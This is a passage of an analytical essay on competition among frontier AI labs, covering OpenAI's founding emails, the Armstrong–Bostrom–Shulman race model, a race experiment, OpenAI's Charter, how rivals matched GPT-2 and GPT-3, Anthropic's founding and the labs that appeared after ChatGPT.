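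The market for researchers also looked competitive, which suggests that more than one lab had the relevant skills. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, listed the pay that OpenAI had to match. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's recruits about $1.25 million a year, Google was paying about $765,000 in cash and stock to a researcher OpenAI wanted, and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash.

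### What a leader could do with its lead

A lab that is far ahead has time to be careful. If it is three years ahead when its systems start to look dangerous, it can stop, spend two years making them safe, and still finish first. A lab that is three weeks ahead would lose the race if it did the same. For people who worry about AI, this is the best argument for having one dominant lab, provided that lab is careful.

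The argument holds only if the lab has a real lead and knows it. The people in charge must also be willing to use up that lead, and after 2014 DeepMind's founders shared that decision with Google, which had shareholders and a second AI group. Everyone else must also accept that one company will hold a very powerful technology alone, at least for a while.

OpenAI's founders did not accept that. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. Musk was describing a rival, so the email is much better evidence of what he feared than of what Hassabis intended. But it explains why outsiders saw the prospect of a single leader as the danger itself, even though people inside DeepMind could see it as a safety measure.

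### OpenAI's founding argument

Emails showing the founders' private reasoning became public because Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a California jury rejected his claims, and according to DW the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed them because he had sued too late. The outcome does not settle whether OpenAI's original purpose made sense. The emails are useful evidence on that question, but they are biased because each side released the ones that helped its case.

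Altman first raised the idea with Musk on 25 May 2015, in a message that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, could start a Manhattan Project for AI and hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn as much as people at a successful start-up.

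A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, part of which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The aim was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a basic requirement. Seven to ten people would start the work, and a board of five would govern it. Altman also wanted to hold back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed to everything.

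The May message justifies founding OpenAI in about three sentences, and in 2015 "anyway" meant that Google would build AI. The message leaves out the possibility that a new lab might make AI arrive sooner, even if nobody could have prevented it. How much sooner depended on how well OpenAI did, and its founders intended it to do very well. OpenAI had half a percent of the GPUs on Sutskever's list, so if chips were a fair measure of effort, its absence would have lengthened the expected wait by about half a percent. If it had grown to account for a third of the total effort, its absence would have made the wait 50% longer.

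OpenAI's founders might answer that their researchers would have been working on AI in any case. This is partly true. OpenAI took Sutskever from Google, and in December 2015 Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole founding team. These researchers resembled Williams's chemist, whose post somebody would fill either way. The money was different, because people who gave to a nonprofit that promised to keep AI out of one company's hands would probably not have given the same sums to Google. Fortune (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

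OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 to counter the threat of counteroffers from competitors. By July 2017, Sutskever was reporting, with some pride, that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. OpenAI's work was now helping Google's researchers, although Altman had proposed the lab so that Google would not be first.

Urgency also played a part. In February 2016 Musk thought that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That may be good advice for an ordinary business, but in a race where moving faster reduces safety, overestimating a rival is harmful because it gives both sides a reason to hurry, even if neither is close to finishing.

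### Two plans that could not both work

OpenAI's founders had their own theory of safety. In March 2016, while preparing answers for a *Wired* journalist, Brockman wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This plan depends on a narrow gap between the best lab and the rest, whereas relying on a careful leader depends on a wide one.

The founders didn't hold to it consistently. When a correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as general AI came closer, but that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. By July 2017 he had adopted the leader's plan for OpenAI, telling Musk that it needed the best AI results every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware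 so that it could set the initial conditions for general AI.

DeepMind could use a lead for safety only if OpenAI stayed far behind, and OpenAI's 2017 plan would work only if DeepMind stayed far behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same point about the United States and China, that at most one party can win. After OpenAI was founded in December 2015, slowing down would have meant DeepMind losing time to a lab created to reach AGI before Google, whereas its earlier competitors mostly had other aims.

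OpenAI did not close the gap quickly. In 2017 it had a negligible number of chips compared with Google, and in December 2018 Musk told its leaders to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it. But a leading lab deciding how many years it can spend on safety has to consider how far its rivals will advance in that time. It cannot pause for ten years if a well-funded competitor is five years behind and catching up.

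In 2017, two years after OpenAI's founders had emailed about Google as a rival to fear, they added China, which gave them a second reason to go faster. On 21 July, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, commenting that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project at some later date.

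### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition could reduce safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. All three worked on such risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their model is simple enough to work through by hand.

Each of n teams has a skill level, c, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

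A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

A larger μ makes skill count for more compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by dropping all its precautions. At μ = 10, dropping them closes only a tenth of the gap.

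The three authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth es to it, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But it would have won 1/n of the time without the cut, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

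s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

Extra teams matter because each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. In a crowded race, a team is unlikely to win, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous.

If each team knows its own skill, x, but not the others', stronger teams take more care. Each team sets its safety level, s, to x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is how strongly each team objects to another team winning.

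When everybody knows everybody's skill, only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to lower its own to s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays whenever es is greater than Δ, so the most safety that the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

This formula expresses the plan to trade a lead for safety. A leader with a skill of 0.9 and a rival at 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.6 when e = 1, and complete safety when e is 0.6 or less. If a third team arrives with a skill of 0.8, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 at e = 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 90%. If the newcomer's skill is 0.2, both figures stay the same. OpenAI in 2015 was more like the weak newcomer, but its founders were trying to make it a strong one.

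Putting numbers into the authors' formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill and enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 10, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
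| μ = 10, e = 1 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case where μ is 1. Ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were ignorant in this way in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard general AI would be, and so could not tell how close they were. Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something within six to nine months that would make important researchers take notice. Demonstrations like that move a field towards the last column.

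### When extra teams do no harm

The table has two exceptions to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If nobody knows any team's skill, the risk of disaster stays at zero as long as μ is at least en. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is zero for ten teams and 9% for eleven. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams always add to the danger in this case, which is inconsistent with their own formula.

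Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. Five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 7.3 at e = 1, or about 3.8 at e = 0.5. The gains are small because the risk is already low by then.

The authors advised encouraging teams to merge, and thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. OpenAI's founders were in effect splitting up the field. They could reply that the model leaves out their reason for doing so. All its teams have the same values, so no team cares more about safety than another, and a new team can never do good by winning in place of a worse one. In the terms of the first section, q is zero by assumption.

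In this model, a founder who cares mostly about safety and little about who wins has low enmity (e) and therefore takes more precautions. Altman's stated reason for starting OpenAI was that somebody other than Google should be first, and Musk's emails express the same preference much more strongly, which implies a high e. They may have been right to fear one company's control of general AI, but in the model that fear reduces precautions whether or not it is justified.

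How the teams are connected may matter as much as how many there are. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers who repeatedly race against their neighbours in a network and tend to copy successful ones. Unsafe development was about as common when every developer had the same number of rivals as when everybody competed with everybody. It became much rarer, in almost all settings, when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. With its two AI groups and its hold on the market for researchers, the Google of 2015 looks more like one of the developers with many rivals than like an equal competitor. However, the simulations do not vary the number of teams in a race, so they don't show what effect one more lab would have.

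### An experiment on falling behind

Theorists had argued for more than a decade that races make people cut corners, but they had little direct evidence from people. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported a test with paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and, after exclusions, analysed 338 from 172 pairs.

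Each player played a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then faced a risk of losing everything, in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

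The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time and those facing 90% chose it 56.4% of the time, which is no real difference. A separate test of each player's taste for gambling did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results, and it chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time.

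These figures are high partly because the game makes a little recklessness very profitable. In the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each over nine rounds, the expected length of a game. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns 99 units on average, after allowing for a 10% chance of losing everything.

The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, this raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9 for players who had just chosen Safe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, the effect was weaker and fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

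The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A player can only get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of habit. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

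Applying any of this to AI labs requires a lot of extrapolation. The players were strangers with a couple of pounds at stake, and a setback hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt people who never entered the race. The tendency to match a reckless opponent seems most likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on the size of the prize. OpenAI's founders did feel that they were behind. On launch day Musk told the team that its rivals had a ridiculous advantage in people and resources. But in the emails, he and his colleagues respond with higher salaries and requests for more chips, and they don't discuss dropping precautions.

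Every player also had exactly one opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether a leader takes more risks after a competitor arrives. Judging OpenAI's effect on DeepMind would require knowing this.

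## 2018 to 2021: OpenAI's Charter, GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI first published its Charter, a page of principles, in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), when it still had far less computing power than Google. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project.

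In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise helps a lot. A runner-up that values the leader's success as much as its own gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can take every safety precaution. The promise therefore does the most good when a lab that is behind makes it, as OpenAI did. But Google's DeepMind was the obvious leader in 2018, and Altman had proposed OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build AGI first. If DeepMind did not count as value-aligned, the promise gave it no reason to slow down.

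Another commitment in the Charter makes the promise less likely to take effect. OpenAI wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab that stays there will rarely see a rival come close to AGI before it does.

### Who decides, and how close is close

OpenAI appointed no outside judge. It decides for itself whether another project qualifies, and a rival that thinks it does cannot demand help.

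That mattered less when OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which the state accepted this arrangement. One is that on safety and security issues the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. It is unclear whether a decision to stop competing would be a safety issue, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the term. If stopping is a safety issue, the directors must ignore the cost to investors, but otherwise they may weigh it.

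OpenAI gave only an example of what "close" means, saying that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the toy model from the first section, a lab with such a chance reaches AGI at a rate of at least 0.35 a year. If only one lab has reached that rate and the others are far behind, the expected wait for AGI is 2.9 years, which leaves time to negotiate and to help. If several equal labs have reached it, the expected wait until the first of them builds AGI is 17 months with two labs and three and a half months with ten. If OpenAI is one of those equal labs, it reaches the threshold at the same time as the others, so none has come close before OpenAI.

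This is roughly the situation in 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman has predicted OpenAI will be running what he considers AGI internally before 2027. As the second section showed, Anthropic took seven weeks to match OpenAI's best benchmark score. Anyone who believes Altman's forecast should probably give Anthropic a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. That would satisfy the Charter's example, but OpenAI could still say it was at least as close.

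The Charter has no test for "value-aligned" either. Anthropic looks like the best candidate, since its founders came from OpenAI and wanted to put safety first. But they left because they wanted a different kind of company, so each side may doubt the other's judgment. OpenAI also didn't specify which project it would help if several qualified, or whether it would lend researchers, hand over chips or share its models. It left such details to "case-by-case agreements", which the other lab would have to accept. An agreement for one of two competitors to withdraw could also conflict with antitrust law.

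### What has happened to the promise

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. The nearest thing to it came in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) recounts that the board offered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, either Altman's job or a merger of the two companies, and that he declined both. A merger would have ended the competition between them, but the offer came out of a leadership crisis, and Dubach doesn't connect it to the Charter.

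OpenAI treated the clause as a serious safeguard in 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* included it among the features of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring that OpenAI proposed in December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and Not For Private Gain judged that the clause's promise would by default have lapsed. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, OpenAI kept both the nonprofit's control and the Charter. Delaware's attorney general announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In California, OpenAI agreed that the company would publish the Charter.

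These agreements protect the promise only weakly. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but the notice rule does not mention changes to the Charter.

In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not mention stepping aside for another lab. The closest he came was saying he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which labs can do while remaining competitors. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes too far. In September, Not For Private Gain found that the Charter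 on OpenAI's website still included the clause about stepping aside, and asked the company to confirm that it remained committed and explain how it would keep the promise. Still, when OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda in June, it named the five new principles as the guide to its work.

Altman's later statements are hard to reconcile with the 2018 promise. In September he argued that no single lab should accumulate outsized power, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In November he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They favored an industry in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner, in a passage that also appears in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. On that view, helping the leader finish first could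 do harm. The promise makes most sense if one project will build AGI well before the others and the main question is whether that project is a good one. By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were describing a future with several powerful labs, which is closer to what Brockman had wanted in 2016.

### How quickly others matched GPT-2 and GPT-3

Withholding a model helps only until somebody else builds a similar one. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it worried that people would misuse it, for example to mass-produce fake news. It released a small version at first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

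By then outsiders had caught up. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released a model of the same size and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. That month Nvidia also announced a model more than five times as large. OpenAI's caution therefore gained about six months. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each.

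OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, at the end of May 2020. It sold access to the model but did not release the parameters, so anyone who wanted to copy GPT-3 had to train a model from scratch. Within about 18 months, five developers or partnerships had announced models at least as large.

| Model to match | Follower | Announced | Parameters | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019, 1.5 billion) | Gokaslan and Cohen: OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6 months |
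| GPT-2 | Nvidia: Megatron-LM | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (end of May 2020, 175 billion) | Huawei: PanGu-α | April 2021 | 200 billion | 11 months |
| GPT-3 | Naver (South Korea): HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 204 billion | 12 months |
| GPT-3 | AI21 Labs (Israel): Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | 178 billion | 14 months |
| GPT-3 | Microsoft and Nvidia: Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | 16 months |
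| GPT-3 | DeepMind: Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 18 months |

Matching GPT-3's size showed that a developer could obtain thousands of chips and make them work together, but not that its model was as good. Huawei trained its model mainly on Chinese text and Naver mainly on Korean, so neither model was a direct substitute for GPT-3 in English. Huawei reported benchmark results only for versions with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Naver described a version with 82 billion in its research paper.

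The number of parameters also leaves out how much text a model was trained on. In March 2022 DeepMind introduced Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and outperformed the company's Gopher, a model four times its size. DeepMind used about the same amount of computing to train both, but trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. Judged by size, Chinchilla would not match GPT-3, although it was clearly better.

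Announcement dates can also overstate how far a lab lagged. DeepMind has the longest lag in the table, but it trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. On MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, Gopher scored 60% and GPT-3 44%. DeepMind therefore had a stronger model about seven months after GPT-3 appeared, before any of the other followers had announced theirs.

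These lags are most useful for estimating the exit counterfactual. If OpenAI had closed the day after it published GPT-3, another lab would probably have built a comparable model within a year. The existence counterfactual is harder to estimate, because every follower in the table could read OpenAI's paper and see that training at this scale worked. Nobody knows how long the others would have waited to spend that much money if OpenAI had not done so first.

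### Anthropic's founding argument

Some of the people who built GPT-3 soon became OpenAI's competitors. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, the first and last authors of the GPT-3 paper, were among Anthropic's founders in 2021. Vox reported in a mid-2023 profile that all seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI and said they had left to build a safety-first company from the ground up. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021.

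The founders published little of their reasoning that year. Their funding announcement was mostly about research into more reliable and steerable AI systems. The fullest early statement of it is Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, so hindsight may have shaped it. Dubach summarizes the founding thesis as being that powerful AI would arrive with or without careful labs at the frontier, and that competition over safety would lead rivals to raise their standards. The founders also believed that good safety research needed frontier models.

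In *Core Views*, Anthropic argued that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably behave well. The claim that such systems are coming regardless is more convincing when there are more labs. In 2015 it rested mostly on Google. By the time Anthropic started, it rested on OpenAI and Google, and several other companies were about to build models as large as GPT-3.

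The argument about research depended much more on there being few labs. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". He had been a theoretical physicist for 15 years and distrusted theory that wasn't tested on real systems. Anthropic conceded in *Core Views* that experiments on small models could in principle be enough, but thought that some serious problems might appear only in more capable systems. In 2021 an outsider could pay to use GPT-3 but could not examine its internals or retrain it. Anyone who wanted to do that with a model of similar quality had to join one of a few companies or start another. Good open-weight models have since weakened this reason, though studying the best models, and how developers train them, still usually requires a job at the lab or its permission.

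Even in 2021, this was an argument for working at a frontier lab, not for founding one, because Kaplan and his colleagues already had access to frontier models at OpenAI. To justify leaving, they also had to believe they could do better work, or have more influence, at a company they controlled.

The hope of influencing rivals, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top", also depended on how many rivals there were. A new lab with two serious rivals needs to persuade only two companies to copy its safety practices. Each further entrant is one more company to persuade, and a single refusal may undo the benefit. Dubach adds that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic the more strongly it competes with them for revenue and contracts. But rivals might ignore Anthropic if it were not a strong competitor.

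### The objection that a third lab adds a competitor

Vox asked whether Anthropic was making AI safer than it would otherwise be or only speeding the world toward catastrophe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team to two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when skill counts for little (μ = 1), enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows how skilled any team is. But the teams in that model all care equally about safety, and Anthropic's founders thought they cared more. In the toy model from the first section, which allows for such a difference, a third lab's extra care must be worth more than five years of preparation. If the GPT-3 lags are a better guide to how fast rivals could follow, the threshold is closer to one year. That is much easier to meet, though the founders were still judging their own carefulness.

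How much a new lab speeds up the field depends on what it adds. Anthropic's founders would probably have worked on AI anyway, and their departure presumably slowed OpenAI, but Anthropic's funding was more likely to be new to the field. By mid-2023 it had raised $1.45 billion, against more than $11 billion for OpenAI. If effort were proportional to funding and these were the only two labs, the same progress would have been expected to take about 13% longer without Anthropic. The true figure was probably smaller, because Google was also spending heavily and had supplied about $400 million of Anthropic's funding, which it could have spent on its own models.

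In *Core Views*, Anthropic responded to the concern about speed by saying it would be careful not to push the frontier forward. It generally did not publish research that would advance capabilities. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and began to release it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Waiting was a sacrifice, since ChatGPT came out in the meantime and captured the market. But a lab that stays behind its rivals to avoid accelerating them gives up some of the influence that comes from leading, and Anthropic did not plan to stay behind. Early in 2023, a leaked pitch deck showed that it hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

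The founders also answered concerns about incentives by pointing to the company's structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some legal protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximize profits. Daniela Amodei, its president, told Vox that it might not be the right company for investors who cared only about returns. Anthropic also planned a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members would own no Anthropic shares and would eventually elect three of the five directors. The founders hoped that people with no financial stake could stop the company if it became dangerous.

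These measures address whether Anthropic would stay careful, but the objection was also about how OpenAI and Google would respond to another rival. The founders' only answers to that were restraint and the hope of a race to the top. *Core Views* contains no equivalent of OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a promise helps most when the lab that is behind makes it, and Anthropic was behind in 2021.

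## 2022 to 2024: the rush of new labs, and whether safety-motivated labs caused it

Anthropic's founders responded to the worry about adding a competitor by promising restraint, and they had to act on that promise within about eighteen months. By the summer of 2022 the company had roughly fifty staff and had trained the first version of Claude. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that releasing it could have made the company rich and famous, but Amodei held it back because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. The race began anyway about three months later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

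In 2024 Amodei said he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In a podcast interview that NDTV covered in February 2026, he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

People close to OpenAI give a less flattering account of the same months. According to *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI had two chat projects under way in 2022, and its officials at one point considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumors of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman, who told his staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. If this account is right, rumors of Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid by withholding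 it.

Both accounts can be true, because they compare what happened with different alternatives. Amodei's alternative is that Anthropic released Claude in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT. The other is that Anthropic never existed, in which case OpenAI might have waited until March 2023. On these figures, Anthropic's existence brought the boom forward by about three and a half months, and would have brought it forward by six and a half if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer. Amodei's restraint therefore delayed the boom by three months, offsetting nearly half of the acceleration that Anthropic would otherwise have caused.

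These figures are uncertain. Reuters relied on four unnamed people, and OpenAI had only considered the March date. One of its two chat projects might have come out sooner for some other reason. Losing Anthropic's founders presumably also slowed OpenAI. In any case, a few months is a small effect compared with drawing new companies into the field, and several appeared soon after ChatGPT.

### Google's response and six new labs

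Google could have built something like ChatGPT first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network used in all GPT models. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Google's leaders did not take his advice until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". They announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April.

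Six new developers matter most for the question of induced entry.

| Lab | Founders and starting date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, March 2022 | To let people talk to computers in ordinary language |
| Moonshot (China) | Yang Zhilin and colleagues, March 2023 | To build general AI |
| xAI (US) | Elon Musk, March 2023, with a public launch in July | To understand the universe, and to offer an alternative to OpenAI and Google |
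| Mistral (France) | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, April 2023 | To give Europe a leading developer of its own, with open models |
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, July 2023 | To do research on general AI out of curiosity, without pressure for quick profits |
| Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, June 2024 | To build a safe superintelligence and no other product |

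Musk's reasons are the best documented. According to Tech.co's *What Is xAI?*, he registered the company's name about two weeks before the publication of an open letter, which he signed, demanding a pause in AI research. In April he told Fox News that an AI seeking "maximum truth" would be the safest kind, because it would find humanity too interesting to wipe out. He also complained that OpenAI had become closed and dependent on Microsoft, and wanted to create a third option besides OpenAI and Google (The Decoder, 2023). By the official launch on 12 July, xAI's mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (McBride, 2023).

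Musk may have been hypocritical to sign the letter while preparing a lab, but it is consistent to want everybody to stop, expect that nobody will, and build in the meantime. According to DailyAI's *Musk's mission for xAI*, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it "in a good way". Altman had made the same argument to Musk in May 2015 about the need for someone to beat Google. Eight years later, Musk was making it about OpenAI, which the two had founded in response to Google.

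### Published methods

The first of four ways safety-motivated labs could have drawn in these entrants is by publishing their methods. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve with more data, parameters and computing power. Four of them, including Amodei and Jared Kaplan, later co-founded Anthropic. The laws made a huge training run a safer investment because a lab could roughly forecast the result.

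The second important method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, a separate model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that this model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, again including Amodei, introduced this version in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, where people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Developers later used it to turn models that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions, which is much of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

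People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether RLHF was safety research, since it also made the models worth selling. Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it was, because later safety techniques could not have existed without it. Even if so, a method can improve safety and still help new competitors get started. Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research, but its founders had already published a good deal of it before they left OpenAI.

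All six entrants used these methods, so publication helps explain how they caught up, but not why they started when they did. The scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper were public by mid-2020, and Huawei, Naver and AI21 Labs trained models of similar size to GPT-3 within 14 months, but none of the six existed before 2022. Publication probably mattered most to DeepSeek, because Liang mainly hired young graduates of Chinese universities who had never worked at a leading Western lab. It mattered less to Mistral and Moonshot, because their founders had written some of the important papers themselves. Mensch worked on DeepMind's Chinchilla, Lample and Lacroix worked on Meta's LLaMA models, and Yang published on transformers with Google researchers in 2019. The transformer itself came from Google, which was not founded for safety reasons.

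### People who left

DeepMind and OpenAI also trained many of the founders. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Simonyan, who had worked there, helped start Inflection. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Levy, who had worked there, helped start Safe Superintelligence. Departures therefore explain these two new labs well. They partly explain xAI, since Musk had co-founded OpenAI and Fortune (2023) reported that most of xAI's first twelve staff had worked at Google or DeepMind. Mistral is a weaker case, with one founder from DeepMind and two from Meta. Moonshot and DeepSeek did not grow out of safety-motivated labs. None of the six founding teams came from Anthropic.

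The toy model overstates the harm from this channel because it counts every new lab as new effort, even when its researchers have only moved from an existing lab. If ten people leave one lab to found another and nothing else changes, the two labs' combined rate of progress and the expected wait stay the same. The departure speeds up the field only if the founders attract money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, or if the two labs work harder because they are now rivals.

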